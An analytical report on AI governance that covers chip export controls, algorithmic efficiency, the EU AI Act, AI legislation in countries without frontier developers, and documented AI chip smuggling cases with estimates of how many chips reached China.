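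### Needing less compute

Even if China never catches up in manufacturing, a given capability may come to need fewer chips. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute required to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. If that continues, a capability that needs C₀ operations today will need

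C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

after t months. A developer with an eighth of the leader's compute has to wait for three halvings to reach the leader's present level. That would take two years at the central estimate, or anything from 15 to 42 months across the range, without a single additional chip.

How far efficiency gains weaken hardware controls depends on what the controls are for. If a government wants to keep everyone else from getting a particular dangerous capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, the controls only delay the problem, because the capability will eventually require too few chips to detect or count. If it wants to stay ahead of a rival, efficiency is less of a threat, because the leader can also apply the better methods, and to more chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown made this distinction in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Better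 methods let more people reach an existing capability, but they also improve what the developers with the most compute can do.

Developers also need compute to test ideas for better methods and to serve customers. Even before the chatbot boom, Nvidia estimated that running finished models made up 80% to 90% of the AI work done on its chips. A country that can train a good model on few chips may still be unable to offer it to hundreds of millions of people.

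Changes in how developers use chips can also make a control less effective. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its limits in October 2023. The chip had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but very fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for running models. Chinese customers had probably bought about 1.5 million of them by the time sales stopped in April 2025.

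Sastry and colleagues said the limits of their proposal include progress in algorithms and specialised models that are dangerous but need little compute. Controls on large clusters would not catch such models.

### Escaping dependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes how states exploit positions like the American one. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off from it. Farrell and Newman call these the "panopticon" and "chokepoint" effects. For example, SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European law, after American pressure.

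Farrell and Newman argue that a state can use a hub on its territory only if it also has laws and agencies that let it direct the companies running the hub. The United States has these for chips, including the foreign-direct-product rules that extend to processors made in Taiwan. Farrell and Newman also expected that states targeted in this way, or afraid of being next, would try to leave the network, build ways around it or use hubs of their own.

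According to ServerNews, Chinese officials began to push companies towards domestic chips after Washington banned the H20. By the end of 2025 the United States had decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200, but these made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in a later quarter. Xu said that Chinese people would not accept outsiders deciding whether they could obtain certain products. China also used a chokepoint of its own by cutting off rare earth minerals and magnets. Patel and colleagues report that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described renewed sales of Nvidia chips as necessary to restart those shipments.

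So using a control can make it less effective, and relaxing it later may not bring the customers back, which is a serious objection to using it for small gains. But China might not have remained dependent even if the United States had held back. The Chinese government had already identified hardware as a weakness in its 2017 plan for AI, but it lacked willing customers for Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. The controls gave those developers a reason to put up with worse chips and unreliable software, and DeepSeek has since released tools that make Huawei's easier to use.

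The United States therefore gave up some future influence so that China would have fewer chips now. Whether that was a good trade depends on how long China takes to close the gap and how much the years in between matter. Someone who expects the most important developments in AI before 2030 will find the trade more attractive than someone who expects them in 2050.

Few other buyers could do the same, since it takes a huge home market, a lot of state money and many experienced engineers. Most countries would have to switch suppliers instead. Xu said Huawei had no plans for large exports while it could not meet demand at home, although it was supplying a limited number of foreign customers. Once Huawei has chips to spare, countries that now accept American conditions because they have no other supplier will find it easier to refuse.

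### Countries that do not hold the input

The American chip controls depend on American authority over the companies that design the chips, and on Dutch, Taiwanese and other firms that supply what those companies need. A country cannot gain either by copying the rules. If Kenya adopted them, they would require licences for exports that no Kenyan company makes. A country without the input can only join such a regime, host part of what it controls, or be subject to it.

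A country's participation matters most when it controls a different part of the supply chain. The Netherlands can withhold lithography machines, Japan other chip-making equipment, and South Korea memory. These countries can also undo much of the American effort by acting late. Patel and colleagues write that Japanese and Dutch controls often followed the American ones by six months, or never came, and that Chinese companies used the gap to order years' worth of equipment. Where a machine from any one supplier will do, the weakest-link problem returns, but it involves a few governments that can negotiate with one another rather than a hundred borders. A country that controls no part of the chain can still join by policing shipments, but this requires customs officers, records and other enforcement capacity that input control was supposed to make less necessary.

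A country that hosts data centres has real power over the computers already inside its borders, but it cannot decide who receives the next generation of chips. Malaysia, for example, could order a data centre to disconnect a customer. But if it sets stricter conditions than Indonesia or Thailand, companies may build the next data centre in one of those countries instead, unless the American government or Nvidia demands the same conditions everywhere.

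The regime affects countries subject to it even if they adopt nothing themselves. They can respond by bargaining, looking for another supplier or managing with fewer chips. Host countries are also affected by policy changes they do not control. Malaysia introduced its own permit for re-exporting American AI chips, and only months later the United States decided to let China buy the H200.

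## AI laws in countries that host no frontier developer

A country with no control over the supply of chips can still pass a law about what AI companies must do, but frontier developers keep most of their staff and money in the United States or China, which makes the law hard to enforce against them. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known model for other legislatures, yet almost all the companies it most needs to regulate are foreign. The EU has leverage over them because they want its roughly 450 million residents as customers, but another country does not gain that leverage by copying the Act.

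### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It defines a general-purpose AI model, roughly, as one trained on a large amount of data that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. It covers anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. These providers must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build products on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

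The Act places stricter duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. These providers must test their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. Most providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. This gives officials a contact within the EU, but the representative may not have assets they can seize.

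Providers have had these duties since August 2025 (models released before then have until August 2027), but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can now demand documents, test a model, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

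These powers are too new to judge by results. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) reported that the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models had only just begun to generate practical experience. The EU's rules for the largest online platforms began to apply in August 2023, and the Commission did not impose its first fine under them, €120 million on X, until December 2025. Little visible enforcement in the first few months under the AI Act would therefore be normal whether or not the Commission intends to be strict.

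The most detailed requirements are in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but Schwab and colleagues point out that signing does not create a legal presumption that they comply. An amendment in 2026 removed the Commission's power to give such codes general validity. Schwab and colleagues also cite a concern from Iradukunda of the ILINA Program that the AI Office has too few resources for its mandate, so the companies may lead the implementation. The Office has hired some outside help, including METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models.

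### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Schwab and colleagues looked at the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, from Britain and Japan to Kenya and Peru, none of which hosts a frontier developer by their definition. Five researchers searched official texts up to 30 July 2026, including statutes, bills and national strategies. They kept provisions aimed at general-purpose AI in four areas: systemic risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions (including monitoring for breaches), and serious incident reporting.

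The team normally made one record for each section of a document. It coded who owed the duty, how binding the document was, and the consequences of ignoring it. If a completed search found nothing in one of the four areas, the team recorded that as a finding. A language model proposed the coding for about four-fifths of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the source.

The search found 382 provisions in 101 documents, but only 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own. Many of the binding provisions apply to someone other than the developer. Britain's twelve are all in two statutes, one on online safety and one on crime and policing, and none imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

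Few rules on evaluation bind the company that built the model. Of 136 provisions, six are binding, and two of those apply to the developer, one in the EU AI Act and the other in South Korea's Framework Act. (The paper's abstract mentions only the EU, which doesn't match the paper's account of Korea.) Ninety of the 136 provide for self-assessment, sometimes as one option among several. Most provisions that call for safety testing do not define a failing result.

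Rules on incident reporting are even weaker. Only three of the 27 provisions the team found combine a deadline with a consequence for missing it. Outside the EU, no binding rule in force requires model providers to report serious incidents.

The study names 144 bodies with some role in governing AI, about four in five of which existed before they took on that role. It classes nine as dedicated AI regulators, but five of these have no enforcement powers. One of the five is Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models that companies choose to submit but cannot order a company to change a model. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body for evaluating AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. The other ten have some ability to detect problems, but not the legal authority or sanctions that normally go with it.

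Some of the most demanding AI bills come from countries with small AI industries. Bills in Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile would require developers to assess or test their models, but none had passed when the study closed. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that critics faulted a 2023 Kenyan bill for lacking effective enforcement mechanisms, and that a Nigerian bill from the same year required risk assessment without sorting AI systems by level of risk. Kenya's 2026 bill would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers.

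### A wider count

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) covers many more countries in less legal detail. Researchers in 135 countries answered a questionnaire about government policies, the steps taken to carry them out, and the work of civil society groups between November 2023 and September 2025. Reviewers checked the answers. Policy in seventeen areas, such as children's rights and public procurement, makes up 60% of a country's score, civil society 10%, and general conditions such as the rule of law 30%. The team deducts points from governments that use AI in ways it considers unacceptable. The average score was about 35 out of 100.

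In the Global South, which the index defines as developing economies, 78% of the framework cases were non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North. A case is one policy area in one country, so a national strategy that addresses six areas counts six times, and the share of laws and strategies that are non-binding may differ from 78%.

Adams and colleagues recorded 76 gains in enforceability since the index's first edition in 2024, 67 of them in the Global North. But 51 of those 67 came from EU law, chiefly the AI Act, which the index counts separately for each of 21 member states. Without those 51, the North has 16 gains and the South nine. EU law therefore accounts for most of the difference in totals, though the gap per country is still wide because the index covers 98 countries in the South and only 37 in the North. Schwab and colleagues instead count the Act once, for the EU, and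 record France and Germany as having no binding rules of their own.

Governments had done something to carry out their policies in 55% of cases worldwide and 45% in the South. These figures may overstate implementation, because the most common activity was holding training courses and workshops, which a government practising institutional imitation could also do. Such training was found in 70 countries, whereas only 28 had set up an independent oversight body.

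Vilas Dhar, who heads an American foundation and wrote one of the forewords to the index, thinks countries in the South lack bargaining power, not legal skill, because they must regulate technology that they depend on and cannot replace. If he is right, they should find it easier to bind local users of AI than foreign developers. Some of the index's examples fit this prediction. Ethiopia's data protection law requires employers to tell staff about automated decisions, and the Kyrgyz Republic's digital code lets people appeal such decisions to a regulator or a court. But a shortage of inspectors would produce much the same pattern, since officials can visit a local employer more easily than a company in California.

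Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026), in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, asked Nigerian lawyers for their views on regulating AI. They invited about 400 members of a lawyers' WhatsApp group to fill in an online form in 2024, and 27 did. Seven other lawyers joined a group discussion that December. Participants thought that existing law was inadequate and that the people meant to enforce it knew too little about AI. "You cannot regulate what you do not understand," one of them said. Another worked for a multinational that used its parent company's AI policy without adapting it to Nigeria.

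People who volunteer for such a survey may well be more worried than their colleagues, and the study records their impressions, not how often officials enforce anything. Okoro and colleagues also mention a contrary case. In 2024 a major commercial bank had to pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for breaking Nigeria's data protection law. Nigerian officials can evidently punish a company within their reach, but the case doesn't show how they would fare against one outside it.

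### What counting provisions cannot show

Both counts measure what governments have written down, so they can understate the pressure on companies. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The central bank of the United Arab Emirates also issued its AI rules as guidance, but a bank that ignores them risks its licence. Chatbots on commercial websites in Chile now identify themselves, although the consumer agency only recommended openness about the use of AI.

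The counts can also overstate enforcement capacity, because Schwab and colleagues recorded the powers each body has on paper but not its staff, budget or technical skill. Their totals also depend on drafting, since a single duty spread over five sections can be recorded five times. They acknowledge that the EU's good coverage is partly a result of their method, because they built their definitions largely from the EU AI Act and other international texts.

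Judging whether a law works requires knowing how often developers break it, how often officials find out, and what happens next. Nobody has that data for any of these countries. The best available evidence is about the incentives companies face and a few cases in which a government acted against a foreign company.

### When a large market's rules spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in an article of 2012 and developed it in a book in 2020. She wanted to explain why companies often follow EU rules in places where nobody requires it. She gives five conditions:

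1. The market is too large for companies to give up.
2. The regulator has the expertise and the sanctions to enforce its rules.
3. Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, as opposed to capital.
5. Companies cannot cheaply follow one standard in that market and another everywhere else. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

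When all five conditions hold, companies adopt the strict standard worldwide. They may then ask their own governments to copy it so that domestic competitors bear the same costs.

The market's size and the divisibility of the rule do different jobs, as a simple model shows. Suppose a company earns a profit π in a market, and complying with the rule there costs c. It can then keep a separate version for that market at an extra cost s, or apply the rule everywhere at an extra cost g. Ignoring fines, it stays in the market if

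π > c + min(s, g)

and if it stays, it applies the rule everywhere when g is less than s.

Suppose the company earns $1 billion a year in Europe. If a European rule requires extra documents, filing them only in Europe might cost $1 million, compared with $10 million to publish them worldwide, so the company files them only in Europe. If the rule instead requires changes to the model, the company might spend $20 million to use the safer model everywhere or $100 million to maintain a second one, so it uses the safer model everywhere.

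If a country where the company earns $5 million writes its own rule, and complying costs $40 million, the company will leave or ignore the rule. If the country copies the European rule instead, complying may cost only another $1 million, because the company has already done most of the work. A small country can therefore get more from a close copy than from a law written for its own circumstances. This counts against the Nigerian lawyers' call for frameworks adapted to local conditions, and against the critics Okolo and Raji cite, who warn that European rules may not suit poorer countries' societies or their capacity to enforce. But the lawyers and critics also have a point, because a company testing a model for the European market has little reason to check how it behaves in Hausa.

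The AI Act's influence abroad therefore depends a good deal on whether companies can comply in Europe alone. Schwab and colleagues describe both sides of a dispute about this. Christoph (2026) argues that AI rules are easier to divide by market than data protection rules were. To comply with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, companies rebuilt their data storage and processing systems, and then had no reason to run less protective ones elsewhere. An AI company can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full paperwork only in Europe. He makes an exception for frontier models, because the rules may eventually require changes to the model itself if the EU specifies them early enough. Iradukunda (2025) took the opposite view of the EU's code of practice. She argues that its safety measures apply to the model itself and that customising a model for each market is expensive, so signatories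 will tend to treat the code as a worldwide minimum.

They may both be right about different measures. Documents are easy to divide by country, and so are filters that check a user's requests before they reach the model, because a company can switch these on or off in each country. Behavior that a model learned in training is much harder to divide. Test results are harder still, since a company that discovers a dangerous capability while testing for the Commission has that knowledge wherever it operates, though it may act on it only in Europe.

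Companies can also hold a product back from a market. In 2024 Meta released models that could handle images as well as text, but its licence excluded users based in the EU, which Meta blamed on regulatory uncertainty. In that case Europeans had access to fewer models, without any added protection for people elsewhere.

If Iradukunda is right, countries outside the EU benefit without passing any law. An expert reviewer told Schwab and colleagues that Switzerland, which has almost no rules on general-purpose AI, is relying on the reach of the EU AI Act. This spares Switzerland the work of writing its own rules, but it gives the Swiss no say in the EU's rules and no remedy if companies later find a way to treat the EU differently.

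### Clearview and ChatGPT in Italy

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, has taken on two American AI companies under the same law, the GDPR, with very different results.

Clearview AI had collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold police forces a tool for searching them. In 2022 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined it €20 million, banned it from collecting more images of people in Italy, and ordered it to delete those it had. Clearview replied that it had no premises or customers in Italy or elsewhere in the EU, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. French, Greek and Dutch authorities also fined the company, bringing the total to more than €90 million. When the Dutch authority announced its fine in 2024, it said that Clearview did not seem to have changed its conduct. The authority also said it was looking into whether it could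 hold the company's directors personally liable.

The Garante had good information and legal authority, at least under its own law, but it could not enforce its decision against Clearview. The company had no European assets to seize or European sales to lose, and American courts generally do not collect fines for foreign governments, so a larger fine would have made no difference. Illinois achieved more than several European regulators because Clearview had to obey a court there. Civil liberties groups sued under a state law on biometric data, and in 2022 Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States.

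In March 2023 the same Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored the service about four weeks later after adding clearer privacy information, an age check for Italy only, and a form with which people across Europe could object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI wanted Italian customers, and probably also feared that other European authorities would do the same.

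The size of the fine matters less to a country considering an AI law than whether companies will behave like Clearview or like OpenAI. Most frontier developers are closer to OpenAI because they sell to the public and to businesses around the world, but they would give up more to keep customers in some countries than in others.

### How much influence other countries have

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks AI laws in countries without a frontier developer can achieve very little. He wants people who care about AI safety to stop pressing these countries to pursue global governance and to start from their national interests. Schwab and colleagues summarize his reasons: the EU AI Act has faltered through repeated delays, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile; the US government treats control over its AI industry as strategic and will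 not let other countries bind it; and technology rules could spread abroad more easily when few politicians paid attention to them.

There is some evidence for this. In December 2025 the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the EU's platform rules, from entering the country. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, to December 2027 or later. However, the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers, took effect on schedule. If the Commission hardly uses them in the next few years, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it lacked the staff or wanted to avoid a US reaction.

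Other countries that host no frontier developer have used access to their many users as leverage, with some success. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X after the company refused to name a legal representative in the country. X paid its fines, appointed a representative, and was back by October. In 2025 a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million penalty against Meta, which had warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram. Meta stayed, and later that year it settled a separate data protection case for $32.8 million.

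A threat to block a service also has to be credible, and AI may make that harder. Brazilians could manage without X for five weeks. If hospitals and banks come to depend on a foreign model, blocking it will hurt them more than it hurts the developer. Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that most countries will never have frontier AI and are the ones that should worry. Growing dependence strengthens his case on this point. Countries that imposed the same conditions together would have more bargaining power, though each would be tempted to exempt its own companies.

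Governments can also set conditions as customers. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline sets testing requirements for suppliers of generative AI, with checks before release and after any major update to the model. A supplier that refuses loses the contract, so officials can enforce the requirements without inspectors abroad or a court order. Leicht distinguishes conditions like these, which specify the evidence a supplier must produce, from conditions that favour domestic suppliers, which he regards as a first step towards harmful protectionism. Schwab and colleagues found no conditions that favour domestic suppliers. The effect of a purchasing rule depends on the budget behind it. A developer might run an extra test for the Japanese government, but it is unlikely to retrain a model for a small ministry.

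Rules on deployers, the organisations that put a model to use, almost entirely avoid the problem of enforcing the law against developers abroad. A bank regulator already has a list of banks, a routine for inspecting them and the power to withdraw a licence. Schwab and colleagues class 55 of the 382 provisions in their study as enforceable soft law. Five documents from financial authorities contain 15 of those 55, but only 21 of the full 382.

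Existing reporting rules have triggers designed for other kinds of incidents. If a bank has to report data breaches, outages and suspicious transactions, a serious AI failure that causes none of these may go unreported. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority dealt with this by telling firms to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. Deployers also cannot see how a developer trained its model, and can do little about a defect except stop using the model.

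Leicht concludes that these countries should concentrate on how AI is deployed, and Schwab and colleagues reply that most of them already do. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether duties on developers are worth having as well. They could be, if a country can rely on another jurisdiction's sanctions. For example, a regulator in Nairobi that keeps good records of serious incidents could send them to the EU's AI Office, which can order a provider to fix a model or withdraw it from the European market. But the AI Office, which answers to Europeans, would decide which cases to pursue.

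How much these laws protect people depends on the harm. Kenya can stop a bank from using a credit model that discriminates against poor women without cooperation from anyone in California. But if a model can help its users design a pathogen, Kenyan law will not stop someone in another country from using the model to do so, and a resulting outbreak could still reach Kenya.

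## AI chips: export controls that depend on other countries' enforcement

AI chips are easier to police than foreign software companies because they have to be kept in a building that local officials could visit, while a developer in California can serve users in Kenya without sending any equipment there. This also means that American chip controls rely heavily on officials in places such as Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Taiwan, because in the largest alleged smuggling cases the chips went elsewhere in Asia before they went to China.

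### The controls from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips, and servers containing them, to China. Nvidia then designed chips for Chinese customers that fell outside the rule. A second rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023, covered those too. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement in a smuggling case, gives the second rule's limits. The limits are based on total processing performance, which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip needs a licence if it scores 4,800 or more, and an H100 scores about 15,800. A chip that scores at least 1,600 also needs one if its performance per square millimetre is high enough, which makes it harder to get round the limit by splitting a large processor into several small ones.

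The H20 stayed under these limits. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the United States imposed a licence requirement on them in April 2025. The Trump administration lifted the requirement in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

In January 2025, the Biden administration announced a licence requirement for chips going to most of the world, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. It was due to take effect in mid-May, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. So American law did not generally require a licence to send Nvidia's best chips to those three countries until 19 November 2026. BIS then began requiring one for all three, as well as for Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements, as MeriTalk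 reported. The same rule covers computing power rented from abroad.

While BIS was adding countries to the controls, it was also easing them for China. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to Chinese companies, and in January 2026 BIS issued a rule to review licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

### How US law follows a chip abroad

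American law distinguishes between exports, which leave the United States, re-exports, which go from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change hands without crossing a border. Fox explains that Congress gave the president authority to control all three, whether the people involved are American or foreign. A Malaysian company that sells a rack of H100s to a buyer in Shenzhen therefore needs a BIS licence, even if no American takes part in the sale.

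For chips made in Taiwan, the controls also depend on the foreign-direct-product rules. In November 2026, BIS put the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed and six related firms on its Entity List, a list of parties that need a licence for any goods under US export controls. It left out "Footnote 4", a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Chris McGuire, a former official, said that without it the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia chips. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate rule already covers advanced chips worldwide. The listing adds a presumption that BIS will refuse a licence, so the omission probably matters mainly for weaker chips.

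BIS agents still need local police to search an office in Penang or arrest someone there, and local customs officers to stop a shipment at the port. Without their help, the US government can put pressure on the supplier, for example by demanding sales records from Nvidia or refusing the next licence. Before November 2026, it had fewer licences to refuse in Southeast Asia because the first shipment was usually legal without one. The supplier's own compliance staff therefore often decided whether a buyer was genuine.

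### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server maker, over the largest alleged scheme to smuggle AI chips to China. They are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside contractor. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* contains the prosecutors' account.

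Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. The firm bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, more than it could have stored or used. To get the orders past Supermicro's compliance staff, the defendants and the executives prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user.

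Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, which sent them to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. At each border before the last one, an officer would have seen a well-known manufacturer sending its products to a company that was allowed to buy them.

The worldwide licence requirement gave the defendants a reason to hurry. In January 2025 Liaw allegedly wrote, "We need to speed these up before May 13!", according to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*. At least $510 million worth of servers allegedly reached China between late April and mid-May. The government never enforced the rule, but announcing it four months ahead may have sped up the shipments the rule was meant to stop.

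Supermicro audited its customer in August 2025, but the defendants allegedly filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of non-working dummy servers. According to the indictment, as described in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026), Sun sent photographs and videos of the dummies to an auditor who was elsewhere, at entertainment paid for by Company-1. When the US Commerce Department came to inspect in December, Sun and a broker allegedly set out some of the same dummies again. Surveillance cameras filmed them using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers.

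An inspector who switched on a few of the machines would have discovered the fraud at once. But the December inspection came about seven months after the biggest known shipments, too late to recover the servers, though it could still help investigators build a case.

The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to smuggle goods. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Liaw's trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Sun's plea does not prove the charges against the other two or establish how many of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

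Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, argued that the individuals had deceived the company too, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

### Operation Gatekeeper

The network in Operation Gatekeeper allegedly hid controlled chips before they left the United States, so US officials had a better chance of catching it. In one part of the case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The US attorney called Hao Global a shell company with virtually no assets, funded by more than $50 million in transfers from people and companies linked to China.

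The $160 million figure appears to include both chips that reached China and chips that were stopped. Fox reports that Hsu bought at least $60 million worth from one supplier. Epoch AI, citing the plea agreement, counts 1,776 chips that reached China, which would be about $34,000 each. The US attorney said that officers had stopped roughly another $100 million worth.

The charges against two other men are allegations. According to Fox, buyers posing as genuine customers claimed the chips were for companies in the United States, Taiwan or Thailand. In May 2025 agents learned about a shipment in a New Jersey warehouse and found people replacing Nvidia's labels with ones for "Sandkyan", which the agents believe is a fake brand. After BIS took the goods, their intended recipient thought an undercover agent had stolen them. A member of the network offered $1 million to get them back but wanted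 them inspected first. Benlin Yuan, who ran an American subsidiary of a Chinese technology company, allegedly helped to arrange the inspectors and agreed to keep them from saying the chips were going to China.

Disguising the chips required little skill. According to *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a New York businessman, Fanyue Gong, hired people to relabel them and sent the workers warehouse addresses through a group chat. One worker told agents that he had done four or five such jobs and suspected "it was not a good thing". The orders sent to the warehouse operator typically gave only the number, weight and size of the pallets.

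Some of Hsu's chips went to China through Singapore and Malaysia. But American agents had access to all the evidence that exposed the New Jersey shipment. They could interview the warehouse operator, send someone in undercover and seize the goods. In the Supermicro case, by contrast, the dummy servers were in another country.

### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case shows how long an investigation can take when the chips are abroad. According to Bloomberg's reporting, quoted by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the remaining 50,000 could have been in storage or lawfully held by another company, so the gap does not prove smuggling. A regulator with a record of each sale and delivery could find out whether any chips were smuggled.

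In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department took the unusual step of describing an open investigation, into the company Megaspeed. Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Commerce agents inspected a Megaspeed site with Singaporean officials and interviewed an executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that the departments' statement announced no charges against Megaspeed, although the statement did say that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six other chip-smuggling investigations.

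BIS took 17 months after the inspection to add Megaspeed to the Entity List. The Straits Times reports in *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion. This is a lower standard than proof that diversion took place. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings. The Singaporean authorities had cooperated with the inspection, and BIS could have listed the company at any time without their permission, so they can hardly be blamed for the whole delay.

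### How many chips reached China

Prosecutors and journalists have described only the smuggling schemes that somebody noticed. A smuggled chip has to be diverted from the legal supply chain and then sold in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways, one based on diversions and the other on sales.

The diversion estimate starts from a list of cases in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Almost 90% of that comes from Supermicro and Megaspeed:

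| Case | Chips | H100e | Legal position |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Supermicro servers | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | One guilty plea, other defendants not convicted |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 | No charges announced |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | Charges in Singapore |
| Li Ming | about 5,600 | about 5,600 | Charges in Singapore |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Guilty plea |
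| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 | about 1,600 | Charges in the United States |

Epoch AI then makes two adjustments. It reduces the figures because some allegations are false or some chips never reached China, and increases them because many cases go unnoticed. In simplified form,

total smuggled = chips in known cases × share that the allegations get right ÷ share detected

Suppose three-quarters of the Supermicro servers and half of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, along with everything in the smaller cases. That would be about 190,000 H100e. If the allegations are 80% accurate and a quarter of all smuggling is discovered, the total smuggled is about 610,000 H100e. It would be about 1.5 million if only 10% were discovered, and about 190,000 if 80% were.

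Epoch AI ran many such calculations with randomly chosen values. It used a median detection rate of 25%, with a 90% range of 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a note. It based this partly on detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It chose a higher rate than those for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier deals. The median result was 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

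The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. For 2025, it widened the range for the number of dealers and allowed for much bigger sellers during the months when the H20 needed a licence. It also assumed that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips and that Chinese companies arrange the rest directly. The median estimate was 700,000 H100e (230,000 to 2.3 million). Selling these chips is legal in China, so dealers can advertise, which makes them easier to count than smugglers elsewhere.

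Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought AI chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's total computing power and 3% of the world's. These figures do not include computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

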